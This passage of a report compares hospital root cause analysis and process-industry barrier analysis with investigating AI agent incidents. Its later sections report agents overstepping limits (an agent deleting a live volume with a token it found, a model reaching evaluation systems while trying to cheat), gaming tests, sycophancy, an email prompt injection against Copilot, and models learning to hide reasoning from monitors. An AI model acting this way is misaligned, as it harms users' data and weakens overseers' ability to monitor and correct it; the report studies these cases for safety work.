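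Two reviews of the wider literature seem to disagree about whether RCA makes care safer. *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety* (Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García et al., 2020) found 21 studies published up to December 2018, only two of which could "to some extent" link RCA to safer care. It concluded that RCA is useful for identifying causes but not for putting effective preventive measures in place. *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (Shah, Falconer and Cimiotti, 2022) reviewed ten studies from the Department of Veterans Affairs, all of which reported improvements after hospitals acted on RCA recommendations.

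The department may be better at RCA. It created the action hierarchy, and its methods inspired the Norwegian guidelines. But the ten studies all looked back at past events, and they measured success in different ways. Such studies are prone to crediting RCA wrongly, because a hospital is most likely to act after an unusually bad run, which tends to end whatever the hospital does. Hospitals may also be keener to publish their successes. The reviews are compatible if RCA can reduce harm in organisations that take the repairs seriously but usually doesn't elsewhere, though it would take a controlled trial to establish that. Bowie and colleagues noted the lack of such trials in 2013, as did Kellogg and colleagues in 2017.

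### Why the repairs stayed weak

Peerally and colleagues believe that RCA has potential, but that hospitals borrowed it from other industries without adopting what made it work there. They describe eight faults. The last column of the table below sorts these faults by origin. This sorting is not from their paper, and several faults could reasonably go in a different category.

| Fault | What happens in hospitals | Main origin |
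|---|---|---|
| The search for "the" root cause | A simple story replaces several interacting causes | Accident model |
| Poor investigations | Local staff do work that other industries give to experts | Execution, time |
| Political hijack | Teams stop at a cause that suits everybody | Politics, time |
| Weak risk controls | Reminders take the place of redesign | Mixed |
| Poor feedback | Staff who reported the event don't hear what came of it | Execution |
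| One incident at a time | Nobody sees the pattern across cases or hospitals | Mixed |
| Confusion about blame | Managers promise "no blame" while courts and employers still punish | Politics, law |
| Many hands | Suppliers contribute, but the hospital cannot make them change | Politics, authority |

The accident model does the most damage when it leads a team to stop investigating once it finds a person's mistake. In Hong Kong, 30 per cent of the root causes were "violations" of a policy or guideline. Many of those reports said that the person had forgotten a step or had not been aware of the situation, and showed no sign of the deliberate choice that "violation" implies. The investigators did not ask why somebody would forget that step. IHI's guidance rejects "human error" as a root cause for this reason.

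Even the name is part of the difficulty, because it suggests a single cause. PSNet's *Root Cause Analysis*, an introduction on a US government website, mentions a proposal to call the method "systems analysis" instead. Looking for one cause works especially badly for some events. *The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a 2025 review of research on community mental health services, reports that investigators in those services rarely find a root cause, and that some researchers consider the method unsuitable for rare and complex events such as suicide. Hong Kong's figures are consistent with this. Only three of its RCAs made no recommendations, and all three concerned inpatients who had died by suicide.

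But the accident model cannot be the whole explanation, because panels often identified a problem in the system and still recommended training. The Hong Kong panels attributed 249 root causes to the system, slightly more than the 233 they attributed to staff behaviour. Of those 249, 87 were problems with education or training, for which more training is a natural answer. The other 162 were problems such as poor communication, equipment and working conditions, yet the panels made only 18 strong recommendations.

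Lack of skill and time probably explains much of this. Hong Kong's hospital authority had last run central RCA training in 2009. In the Scottish survey, 89 per cent of respondents had received a day's training or less, and more than half had not taken part in an investigation since. Among those who had, 55 per cent said lack of time was always or sometimes an obstacle, and 34 per cent said the same of unwilling colleagues. A part-time team with a few weeks to report can organise a class but would struggle to redesign equipment.

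Several people who wrote the review that found only two positive studies also signed *Root Cause?* (Mira Solves, Carrillo and colleagues, 2019), a letter arguing that most RCAs identify causes successfully. The signatories think the repairs usually fail because the work then passes to people who took no part in the analysis. The letter gives no data for this, but it is consistent with the Norwegian procedure, in which the team's formal role ends before anyone decides what to do.

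Politics affects what goes into the report. Peerally and colleagues describe teams that settle on "a cause of mutual convenience" and leave out anything the hospital cannot or does not want to fix. Fear of punishment also affects what staff tell the team. Paradiso recounts the case of RaDonda Vaught, an American nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug in 2017 and reported it herself. The patient died. Federal inspectors found many failings at the hospital, but Vaught lost her job and licence, and a jury convicted her of negligent homicide. Nurses who remember the case have good reason to tell an RCA team as little as possible.

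A hospital that replaced RCA with Leveson's CAST would address the faults that come from RCA's accident model, but it would still have the same part-time investigators, the same deadlines and the same lack of power over its suppliers. CAST also takes longer, so investigators might be even shorter of time.

### England drops the universal RCA

*Exploring a root cause analysis team's experience with involving patients* (2026) reports that RCA is still widely used internationally despite doubts about whether it prevents repeat events. England changed course in 2022, when NHS England, the national body overseeing the public health service, introduced the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework. Hospitals previously had to investigate every "serious incident", normally by RCA. Now each organisation writes a plan saying which kinds of incident it will study in depth, based largely on what it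 expects to learn. It can respond to others with a short team discussion or by reviewing several similar cases together. The framework still required a full investigation of some events, including those on a national list of "never events", such as surgery on the wrong part of the body.

This addresses several of the eight faults. A hospital that has already investigated ten similar falls can put its effort into repairs instead of investigating another, and reviewing cases together may reveal patterns that no single case would show. Hibbert and colleagues had recommended something similar for Victoria. The framework does not by itself make the repairs stronger, and it gives hospitals no new power over the companies that make their equipment.

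It is hard to measure whether patients are safer as a result. The number of investigations should fall even if care stays the same, because hospitals may now open fewer of them. The health service also changed its national system for recording incidents around the same time, so totals from before and after are hard to compare. A convincing evaluation would track a few harms that hospitals had counted the same way throughout, and compare early adopters of the framework with late adopters.

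### Is a new prompt rule like retraining?

A software company could establish exactly why an agent deleted a volume and still respond with the easiest instruction, as the Hong Kong panels did. For an agent, that usually means another sentence in the prompt. Companies have less excuse than hospitals for stopping there, because strong repairs to software can be quick. Railway extended its undo window within a week, whereas a hospital that wants safer tubing may have to wait for a manufacturer to design it. But a company can only make such repairs to controls it owns. PocketOS could not add an undo window to Railway's API or retrain Anthropic's model, so, like the hospital, it depended on other companies for those repairs.

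Adding a rule to a prompt resembles retraining staff because both give instructions and then depend on compliance. It can also fail for the same reason. Paradiso argues that managers should retrain a nurse only if the nurse lacked some knowledge, since people often depart from a policy they know well because they cannot follow it as written. If Cursor's rule already covered databases, repeating it more firmly would be much like re-emphasising the sponge-counting policy.

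The resemblance is only partial, though. IHI's main objections to training are that staff leave, staff forget, and teaching one person does nothing for colleagues in the same position. A company can give every copy of its agent a rule at the start of every task. The agent may still give the rule too little weight, especially late in a long task, but it won't take the rule as a punishment and stop reporting mistakes, which is a real risk when retraining nurses.

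The bigger difference is that a company can test the rule straight away. Engineers could build a copy of the PocketOS environment containing mismatched credentials, a powerful token in an unrelated file and a volume of dummy data. They could then run the agent 300 times with the old prompt and 300 times with the rule added, and count the deletions. If the agent deletes the volume in 30 runs without the rule and in none with it, the rule has made a difference in that situation. If it never deletes the volume under either prompt, the engineers haven't reproduced whatever led to the incident, and the lack of deletions with the new prompt is little evidence that the rule works.

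The engineers would also need to run the test enough times. If the runs are independent and each has a probability *p* of a deletion, the chance of seeing no deletions in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 300 clean runs, they can therefore be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 per cent. That limit may still be too high, because a company that gives its agents 50 such tasks a day could lose a volume every two days at that rate. To bring the limit down to one in 1,000, the engineers would need about 3,000 clean runs, which is feasible for software but not for cataract operations.

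This lets engineers judge a prompt rule by its results as well as its place in a hierarchy, the kind of evaluation Liberati and colleagues wanted for hospitals. A rule that prevents every deletion in 3,000 varied runs deserves more trust than an untested one, though a token that cannot delete volumes is still safer. The result applies only to situations like those in the test. An agent that has learned not to delete volumes might overwrite one instead, or behave differently if it recognises the environment is artificial. A new version of the model may also respond differently to the same rule, so the engineers would have to repeat the test after every upgrade.

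## What did the process industries learn from investigating by barriers?

The process industries (refineries and chemical plants) have long estimated how often their controls fail and used the figures to predict how often accidents will happen. Running an agent 3,000 times to find out how often a prompt rule fails produces the same kind of estimate. The process industries call a control that could stop an accident by itself a "layer of protection" or a barrier.

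Investigating by barriers suits the process industries. Engineers know which liquids in a plant burn, when they boil and how much pressure each vessel can take. Technicians can test an alarm by creating the condition it is meant to detect. Plants also use large numbers of similar valves and sensors, so engineers can roughly estimate from past failures how often a new one will fail.

### Putting numbers on barriers

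The usual calculation is layer-of-protection analysis. AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, traces its standard handbook, published in 2001, to discussions at a 1997 conference. The analyst chooses one accident scenario and estimates how often the event that starts it occurs. Each layer then gets a "probability of failure on demand", which is the proportion of occasions when the plant needs the layer and it doesn't work. With three layers, the expected number of accidents a year is

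*f* = *f*₀ × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃

where *f*₀ is the yearly frequency of the starting event and each *p* is one layer's probability of failure.

Suppose a valve sticks once every 10 years, and each time a tank begins to overfill. An operator who hears an alarm fails to stop the flow one time in 10, an automatic shutdown fails one time in 100, and a wall around the tank fails to contain the spill one time in 10. Multiplying the four rates gives an average of one accident every 100,000 years.

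Engineers can also work backwards from a target. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes using the method to find how much a safety system must reduce the risk. The alarm and the shutdown here together limit accidents to one in 10,000 years. If the target is one in 100,000 years, the wall must fail no more than one time in ten.

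These figures rank the layers, which the counterfactual test could not do. The shutdown cuts the risk a hundredfold, and each of the other two layers cuts it tenfold.

Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis*, a guide from a safety consultancy, points out that the multiplication is valid only if the events are independent. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, lists independence first among four requirements for a protection layer from an international standard. A layer should also be specific to the hazard, dependable and open to audit.

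Suppose the three layers share something, such as a power supply, whose failure disables them all on 0.01 of demands. The chance that all three fail is then 0.01, plus the small chance that they fail separately. The estimated accident rate rises to about 0.001 a year, a hundred times the original estimate. Making every layer ten times as reliable would barely lower it, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the power supply.

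| Case | Calculation | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent layers | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.00001 |
| The same layers with a shared dependency | 0.1 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) | About 0.001 |
| Independent layers, 1,000 attempts a year | 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 0.1 |

The last row illustrates an AI agent that keeps trying, and is not an estimate for any real system. The layers are as reliable as in the first row, but the agent tests them 1,000 times a year instead of once in ten years, so the expected rate is one accident per decade. The calculation assumes that every attempt has to get past all three layers, that the layers fail randomly and independently each time, and that the agent learns nothing from being stopped.

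Software often breaks these assumptions. A wrong permission setting usually stays wrong until somebody changes it, so the thousandth attempt may go exactly like the first. An agent that learns is more worrying. If it can keep its progress, it needs on average 10 attempts to pass the first layer, 100 for the second and 10 for the third, or 120 in total. If it had to start again from the first layer after each failure, it would need 10,000 on average. At 1,000 attempts a year, the agent that keeps its progress would succeed about eight times a year.

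### The explosion at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, were restarting a tower that separates lighter from heavier petroleum liquids. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's report *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how the operators pumped flammable liquid into the tower for more than three hours without letting any out. At 1:04 pm, their screen showed about 8 feet of liquid, but the liquid had reached 158 feet in the 170-foot tower.

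The tower overflowed into a pipe, and the pressure opened three relief valves. The valves sent the liquid to a blowdown drum, a vessel for emergency discharges with a tall stack open to the air. The drum overfilled, liquid shot out of the stack, and a cloud of vapour formed and caught fire, probably when an idling pickup truck backfired. Fifteen contract workers died in or near temporary trailers, the closest 121 feet from the drum. Another 180 people were injured.

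An investigator working from a list of failed equipment would have found many faults. The first three columns of the table below follow the Board's findings, and the last column lists the repairs that such a list would suggest.

| Equipment | Purpose | State on the day | Obvious repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level transmitter | Show operators how full the tower was | Showed the level falling as the tower overfilled | Recalibrate it |
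| High-level alarm on the tower | Give a separate warning | Silent, probably because worn parts had jammed | Replace the parts |
| Sight glass | Let staff see the level directly | Too dirty to see through | Clean it |
| High-level alarm on the drum | Warn that the drum was filling | Silent, probably because of a damaged float | Replace the float |
| Manual vent valve | Let operators release gas | Failed to open in a test before the restart | Repair it |

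The last two failures did not cause the tower to overfill, although a working alarm on the drum might have given some people time to leave. A better list would also have noted that the tower had no automatic shutdown for a high level and that the drum was not connected to a flare, which burns off waste gas. The finding that the trailers were too close matters as much as any other, because every death happened in or around them and a company can move trailers without understanding its safety culture.

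### Why so many layers failed together

The instruments were less independent than they looked. Technicians needed the sight glass to check the transmitter's calibration, so a dirty glass made both less reliable. Data sheets were out of date, and the technicians had no written procedures for testing the instruments. They often tested the drum's alarm by pushing its float with a rod, which hid the damage to the float. The maintenance software let staff close a job that nobody had done. Staff had already reported faults in the transmitter, the sight glass and the vent valve, but the restart went ahead.

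Poor maintenance was therefore a shared dependency, like the power supply in the example. An earlier safety review had made matters worse by citing the transmitter and the alarm as reasons to rule out an overfilled tower, even though neither was on the refinery's list of critical instruments. BP planned to apply layer-of-protection analysis to the unit in 2008. An earlier analysis might have exposed the problem, but only if the analyst had asked for the alarm's test results. An analyst who instead took a typical failure rate from a handbook would have assumed that the alarm, which failed to sound, would work nine times out of ten.

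The investigators then asked why maintenance was poor. BP had taken over the refinery when it merged with Amoco in 1999. Soon afterwards it demanded a 25 per cent budget cut across its American operations, and PBS (2010) lists inspectors among the reductions at Texas City. BP set a target of another 25 per cent cut for 2005. The central training department for the area shrank from 28 people to eight.

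The Chemical Safety Board linked cost-cutting to the explosion by tracing particular decisions, which is stronger evidence than the budget cuts alone, since many companies cut costs without an explosion. In 2002, a project team considered connecting the drum to a flare but rejected the option because the study of the unit's relief valves, delayed by budget cuts, was not up to date. The same year, engineers building a flare line for a neighbouring unit asked whether to make it large enough to serve this one too. The refinery manager declined, citing the budget and uncertainty about future regulations, and the smaller pipe saved $150,000. A list could record that the drum had no flare, but managers would need this history to see how they had twice come close to having one.

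Eight serious incidents between 1994 and 2004 had also served as warnings. In each, the drum released flammable material, and in six a vapour cloud formed at or near ground level. According to the report's summary, neither Amoco nor BP investigated these incidents, but a later chapter says they investigated three, so at least five went uninvestigated. In one 1994 incident, another tower in the same unit overfilled while a faulty transmitter misled the operators, as happened in 2005. The next review of the unit's hazards, in 1998, did not mention that incident.

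High liquid levels were common when this tower restarted, and the operators had seen many of those restarts end safely. BP had a program for recording when equipment went outside its limits, but nobody had set an upper limit for the level in the tower or turned on the program's reports to managers, so the managers had no record of the high levels.

### A reassuring number

Texas City had a very low rate of personal injuries, which BP treated as a sign that the plant was safe. BP counted a death the same as any other recordable injury when calculating this rate. OSHA, the federal workplace safety regulator, also concentrated its inspections on sites with high injury rates.

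At the Chemical Safety Board's request, BP set up an independent panel chaired by the former US secretary of state James Baker. Its members included Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STAMP (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). The panel assessed safety management at BP's five American refineries but did not try to determine the causes of the explosion. Izundu, in the *Oil & Gas Journal*, quotes the panel's conclusion that BP had "mistakenly interpreted" improving injury rates as a sign of acceptable process safety, meaning the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases.

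A refinery can reduce falls by giving people better boots and handrails while its alarms deteriorate. Because falls are common and explosions are rare, the injury rate may improve every year even as an explosion becomes more likely. A software company could make the same mistake if it judged its agent's safety by the number of bugs in the code. A drop in that number would be weak evidence that the agent won't delete a customer's data.

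BP's own investigation put more emphasis on the staff. The company named employees' failure to follow procedures as one of the critical factors, according to EHS Today's *BP* (2005). Operators had departed from the startup procedure, which required them to drain liquid from the tower. But the federal investigators found that the procedures were outdated and did not address recurring problems, so operators came to think they could alter them. The operators had also worked 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row and were probably tired. Retraining them would not have fixed the procedures or the work schedule.

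Paperwork also failed as a safeguard. The Board described a "check the box" mentality, in which people signed off on unmet requirements. One such requirement was a pre-startup review, which should have confirmed that all non-essential people had left the area. Staff carried out none of its steps for this restart.

Repairing the five tower instruments on the equipment list would not have prevented two later incidents at Texas City. In July 2005, a pipe failed in a different unit and caused $30 million of damage, and another unit had a serious incident in August. Both involved poorly maintained equipment, and better maintenance across the refinery might have prevented them. This evidence for the systemic explanation comes from events after the disaster, so hindsight about the explosion cannot account for it.

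### Lessons that other plants had already paid for

*Failure to learn* (Hopkins, 2008) compares Texas City with a 1998 explosion at Esso's gas plant in Longford, Australia, which killed two workers and interrupted the state of Victoria's gas supply for two weeks. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist, gave expert evidence to the official inquiry into Longford. Esso's defence was operator error, and Hopkins thinks companies often respond to major accidents in this way, according to *Safety and accident analysis* (Understanding Society, 2019), a blog post on his work. The book's title refers to the many warnings BP had received from the wider industry, its other sites and Texas City itself (Human Factors 101, *People can forget to be afraid*, 2023).

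One of the industry's warnings closely resembled the eventual accident at Texas City. In July 1994, staff at a Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, pumped liquid into a distillation tower for several hours while the outlet was shut. Their instruments gave misleading readings, and the resulting release led to a fire and explosion. Britain's safety regulator published its findings in 1997 and recommended an automatic device to stop the flow, but the Texas City tower still had none eight years later.

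BP overfilled another tower at its refinery in Whiting, Indiana, in December 2005, less than nine months after the explosion. Again, the outlet was closed during a restart and the level transmitter failed. Flames shot out of two furnaces. BP's investigators recommended an additional level indicator and repairs to two broken pressure gauges. Those are sensible changes, but the transmitter that failed was itself newly installed, and it had not prevented the same kind of accident.

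The British chemical engineer Trevor Kletz gave his 1993 book *Lessons from Disaster* the subtitle *How Organisations Have No Memory and Accidents Recur*. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, he argues that industrial accidents happen because "we do not use available knowledge", not because nobody knows how to prevent them. The overfilled towers fit this description: the danger was known in Milford Haven in 1994 and documented in Texas City's own files, but that knowledge did not reach the people who designed and ran the tower in 2005.

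By the time of the anniversary review in 2025, the Board had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations as successful. An industry standard now bans lightweight wooden trailers from hazardous areas, and other standards cover worker fatigue and measures of process safety. In the recommendation that remains open, the Board asks OSHA to make companies review the safety effects of mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts before making them. The repairs to physical layers have therefore fared better than the attempt to control one of the pressures that weakened them, although BP did add directors responsible for process safety.

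It is hard to tell how much safer refineries became. The Texas Tribune's *10 years ago, a fiery blast killed 15 refinery workers* counted at least 58 deaths at American refineries in the decade after the blast, slightly fewer than in the decade before it. Such totals mix falls with explosions, so they have the same weakness as BP's injury rate.

### How deep do the lessons go?

Disasters attract good investigators, but most incidents get a short internal report. Anders Jacobsson studied what companies learn from these reports after 40 years in the process industry. His thesis, *Methodology for Assessing Learning from Incidents* (2011), includes a study he did with Åsa Ek and Roland Akselsson of more than 1,900 reports from six Swedish sites. They graded each report by how widely the company applied the lesson, how much the organisation changed and how long the change was likely to last.

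| Level | What the company learned | Example | Average share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing beyond the repair | Staff replace a broken part | 25% |
| I | A very local lesson | A shift discusses the event and notes it in a logbook | 50% |
| II | A documented local lesson | Managers rewrite one procedure | 18% |
| III | A lesson for the whole process unit | Engineers change every pump of that type | 6% |
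| IV | A lesson for the whole site | Managers revise the site's engineering standards | 1% |

Many incidents deserve only a small response, so the researchers also estimated the level that each company could have reached. The companies' average levels ranged from 36 to 86 per cent of that potential, and five of the six were below 60 per cent. These estimates are less certain than the grades in the table because the researchers had to infer underlying causes that the reports often left out. None of the companies regularly looked for causes shared by several incidents.

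Reporting more incidents did not guarantee better learning. At one company, a manager's campaign almost tripled the number of reports in a year, while the average level of learning fell from 0.8 to 0.6. The extra reports may still have been useful, but someone had to find time to analyse them.

Serious accidents did not always produce deep lessons either. Jacobsson and two other colleagues examined a European Commission database of major industrial accidents, which exists partly so companies across Europe can learn from one another. Only 17 per cent of the lessons reached the level of a whole site or company. The researchers found about three times as many underlying causes as the original reports had given, and that European rules requiring safety management systems had made no significant difference to the pattern of causes.

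A Dutch survey looked at where the process breaks down. Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013), in *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, asked 303 safety professionals in seven sectors, from chemicals to transport, how well their organisations carried out four stages. The proportions who thought each stage worked well were:

- investigating and analysing incidents: 65 per cent;
- planning what to change: 60 per cent;
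- making the changes: 51 per cent;
- evaluating the results: 38 per cent.

The researchers multiplied these figures and concluded that organisations use less than 10 per cent of their potential to learn. The product is 7.6 per cent, but multiplying assumes that the figures are independent, which is also the mistake in a layer-of-protection analysis with a hidden dependency. If organisations that investigate well also tend to evaluate well, the proportion that does all four well could be as high as 38 per cent. The survey suggests such a link, since a single underlying factor accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in how people rated their organisations' performance. The figures are also based on opinions, and they measure how many people were satisfied rather than how much anybody learned.

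The order of the stages is more informative than the product. Evaluation scored lowest, and 20 per cent of respondents named it as the main bottleneck, while 19 per cent named reporting. Follow-up visits to three companies found no case where anyone had checked whether a change prevented later incidents.

### When the hazard tries another route

Several parts of the barrier method transfer well to AI agents. Engineers can estimate how often an undo window fails by deleting a thousand spare volumes and trying to restore them, whereas a refinery cannot repeatedly overfill a tower to test its safeguards. Engineers can also look for shared dependencies, such as one token that gives access to both the live data and its backups.

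The important difference between a liquid and an agent is what happens after a layer stops it. Purdue University lecture slides show the method as a tree in which the starting event meets one layer after another, and each branch where a layer succeeds ends with "No event". This is reasonable for a liquid, which flows where the pipes lead and doesn't turn back to try another pipe when a valve shuts. An agent may start again from the beginning or take a route that isn't on the tree.

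At PocketOS, the mismatched credentials acted as a control, although nobody had designed them as one, and the agent got round them with the token it found. An analyst who multiplied the failure rates of the test environment's controls would have missed this route, because those controls could all have worked. The analyst also has to ask, for each layer, what the agent can do next if that layer stops it.

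A barrier's failure rate may depend on the agent. An undo window is as likely to work for a careless agent as for a determined one, provided that neither can switch it off, but a prompt rule's failure rate depends on both the rule and the model. If a company adds a second rule, asks the agent to check its own plan and has another copy of the same model review the result, it appears to have added three layers, but a single misreading of the situation could defeat them all. Multiplying their separate failure rates would be misleading, as would counting the tower's instruments without checking who maintained them.

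Chemical hazards can also change, as the new catalyst at Moerdijk showed, but a laboratory test could have found that change. An agent's behaviour may vary with the wording of the task, what the agent has just read, and the version of the model. A failure rate measured last year on a different model is therefore much weaker evidence than last year's figure for a pressure valve.

Blocked attempts have an importance that incident lists tend to hide. Suppose an agent tries 1,000 times to use credentials outside its task and the permission system refuses every time. There would be nothing to explain in a conventional post-mortem, because the control worked and no harm followed. In a layer-of-protection analysis, those refusals count as 1,000 demands on the permission system, so the analyst should revise the frequency of the starting event, and somebody should ask why the agent keeps trying.

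## How can investigators tell what part an agent's judgment played?

Writers on safety often say that human error is a symptom of deeper problems. This idea underlies Dekker's field guide and IHI's refusal to accept "human error" as a root cause. If it also holds for AI agents, an investigator should examine the tools, instructions and permissions behind an agent's choice, but if it doesn't, concentrating on those may miss the cause.

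AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports a case that only partly fits the maxim. Its staff accidentally misconfigured a test of hacking ability, which made the task impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The misconfigured test was the underlying problem that the maxim predicts, but a model that gave up and reported the problem would not have set off the alert.

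### Does the maxim hold for a model?

The maxim depends on four assumptions about people: that they mean well, that a competent colleague would have done much the same, that their surroundings are easier to change than they are, and that they hide mistakes when they expect punishment.

An investigator can't assume that a model "means well", because that depends on its training. Ezell and colleagues point out that users may reward answers that please them over correct ones, and that training can accidentally reinforce goals such as acquiring resources. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. The company suspected that several changes had combined to cause this, although each had looked beneficial alone.

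The assumption about colleagues explains why replacing the pilots in Dekker's case would have achieved little. For agents, investigators can test that assumption by giving the same job to a different model. Canale and Soulis (2026) did something close to this with simulated office work in *ReplayRCA*. An agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 repeatable failures on 20 tasks. An agent running on Qwen 3.8 Flash made 210 attempts at 70 tasks, including those 20, and produced no repeatable failures, so replacing the model would have solved most of the problem.

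The assumption about surroundings is also weaker for AI agents. A company can switch models in an afternoon, and a developer can retrain one, although Ezell and colleagues cite evidence that editing a model can make it worse at other things. A model has no job to lose, but training can affect it much as fear of punishment affects a person. The same paper cites a 2025 OpenAI study showing that penalising a model for writing about cheating could teach it to hide the cheating.

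The biggest difference between a model and a human worker is that every copy of the model runs on the same weights, the numbers that training sets. A tendency to force its way past obstacles is therefore present wherever the model is used, while a reckless nurse endangers only the patients on one ward. The tendency is closer to what Reason called a latent condition than to one worker's lapse. If a model takes a drastic step once in 100,000 tasks and companies give it a million tasks a day, there will be about ten incidents a day, probably at ten different companies. Each company could write an accurate post-mortem about its own permissions without discovering the other nine incidents.

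So the maxim applies to agents with one change. An agent's mistake may well be a symptom of deeper trouble, but that trouble may be in the model.

### Blameless review and responsibility

Many software companies hold "blameless" reviews, which describe what people did without accusing them, so that staff will speak openly. Reviewers don't need to protect a model's name this way. Leaving out the agent's choice in order to be fair to the agent removes evidence from the review without helping anyone.

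The custom protects the source of information, and that part is worth keeping. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists several ways training might make reasoning text less informative, including graders accidentally seeing the text and pressure from monitors. A developer that finds alarming reasoning after an incident will want to train it away. If it penalises the text directly, the agent may behave the same way in the next incident but give a more reassuring explanation.

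Responsibility stays with people and companies. The developer is responsible for the model's tendencies, the company that built the agent for its rules and guardrails, and the company that uses it for its access and supervision. "The agent chose to delete the volume" can correctly describe a cause, but the agent can't compensate anybody. Even if a post-mortem doesn't blame the model, the developer should still have to explain how it trained the model. Assigning responsibility gets harder if nobody can find out why a model acted, a concern *Suspicious Minds* (Winter, 2026) raises about AI that people cannot monitor.

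### A chain of causes and the records to test it

Investigators can use a framework from Ezell and colleagues that sorts causes into three groups, which form a chain. System factors, which are the same wherever the agent runs, make it prone to an error. Contextual factors, which are specific to a particular job, trigger the error. The third group, cognitive errors, leads directly to the harm. The table applies the framework to PocketOS, and the causes it lists are hypotheses.

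| Group | What it covers | Possible cause at PocketOS | Records that would test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the scaffolding (code that connects the model to its tools) | Training that rewarded finishing a task over stopping to ask | Training documents, change logs, Cursor's instructions and guardrail logs |
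| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the available information | An overly powerful token, and an API that did not show which environment the volume belonged to | The user's request, the files and replies the agent read, the token's permissions |
| Cognitive errors | Observation, understanding, decision-making and execution | The agent mistook live data for a test copy, or recognised it and deleted it anyway | Reasoning text and the full sequence of commands |

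The categories overlap. For example, a badly chosen reward is part of the system, but it also defines the task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to use whichever category leads to a useful fix.

"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" lists 18 kinds of record under three headings: activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about tools. Only five help to identify cognitive errors: the reasoning text, the agent's responses and actions, details such as timestamps, the system's settings, and access to the model itself. The settings and the access are mainly useful for reconstructing the incident. An investigator with only a customer's records may therefore learn a lot about the context but little about the agent's judgment, which is roughly the situation in the PocketOS case.

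The paper's own example has the same gap. In 2025, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data. Copilot may have mistaken the instructions for a trusted request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied. The public information didn't show which. An investigator who takes as long as a hospital team might also find the logs gone. Anthropic at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and some customers had agreements under which it stored nothing.

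The researchers drew partly on the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which aviation investigators use and which has four levels: organisational influences, unsafe supervision, preconditions for unsafe acts, and the unsafe acts themselves. The last two correspond roughly to contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors have no close equivalent in HFACS because pilots, unlike AI agents, are not designed. An agent's developer makes decisions about its training, and these leave documents that an investigator can ask for.

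HFACS covers management better than Ezell and colleagues' framework does. For Amazon's December outage, their framework can record the agent's broad role under excessive access to tools, but it has no obvious place for the managers who let the work go ahead without a second person's approval. An investigator could easily add the top two levels of HFACS to it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey, gives some reason to do so. It cites an analysis of more than 1,600 runs by teams of agents in which poor coordination and system design did as much harm as individual model errors.

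### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write reasoning text before they act, which gives investigators a kind of record they don't have for a pilot's thoughts before a crash. Ezell and colleagues note that an OpenAI agent's reasoning text during one evaluation contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests of its code. Reasoning text like this is better evidence than the explanation the PocketOS agent gave afterwards.

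*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls reasoning text faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer. Reasoning text often doesn't meet this standard. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when nine models settled on an answer internally with when the answer appeared in their text. The two often didn't match, most commonly because the model kept writing out reasoning after it had settled on the answer. The models were fairly small, had public weights, and were tested on reasoning problems, so the finding may not apply exactly to a large agent working with files and commands.

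The outlook for monitoring AI systems worsened between 2025 and 2026. In July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) described reading models' reasoning as a promising but imperfect way to catch misbehaviour, and warned that it might be fragile. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), based on interviews with 25 experts for AISI, still rated reasoning text the most informative signal available, though under significant pressure. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that by December, pre-release tests of new models had shown that several properties that make AI systems monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

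Part of the reason is that better models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found this in models that predict text better, and also found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable.

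An investigator should give more weight to reasoning that counts against the agent than to reasoning that clears it. If the agent wrote "this is live data, but deleting it will fix the error", a simple misreading is unlikely. If it wrote "this volume belongs to staging", it may have misread the situation, or it may have written a plausible reason for a step it was going to take anyway.

Investigators outside the AI developer may not get the text of an agent's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026), which surveyed what AI companies disclosed in May 2026, found that OpenAI gave customers summaries of the reasoning instead of the original, and that some of Anthropic's models omitted it by default. A company investigating its own incident might then have to ask the developer for the most useful record.

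### Questioning a copy

An investigator can load the log of an incident, up to just before the harmful step, into a fresh copy of the model and ask what it is about to do and why. The investigator can repeat this a thousand times with different wording without one answer affecting the next, whereas a human witness would remember the earlier questions and get tired of them.

The weakness is that the copy produces a new explanation from the same log the investigator reads, rather than recalling the incident. A thousand matching answers show that the model explains such a log consistently, but they could all be wrong in the same way because the copies share the same weights.

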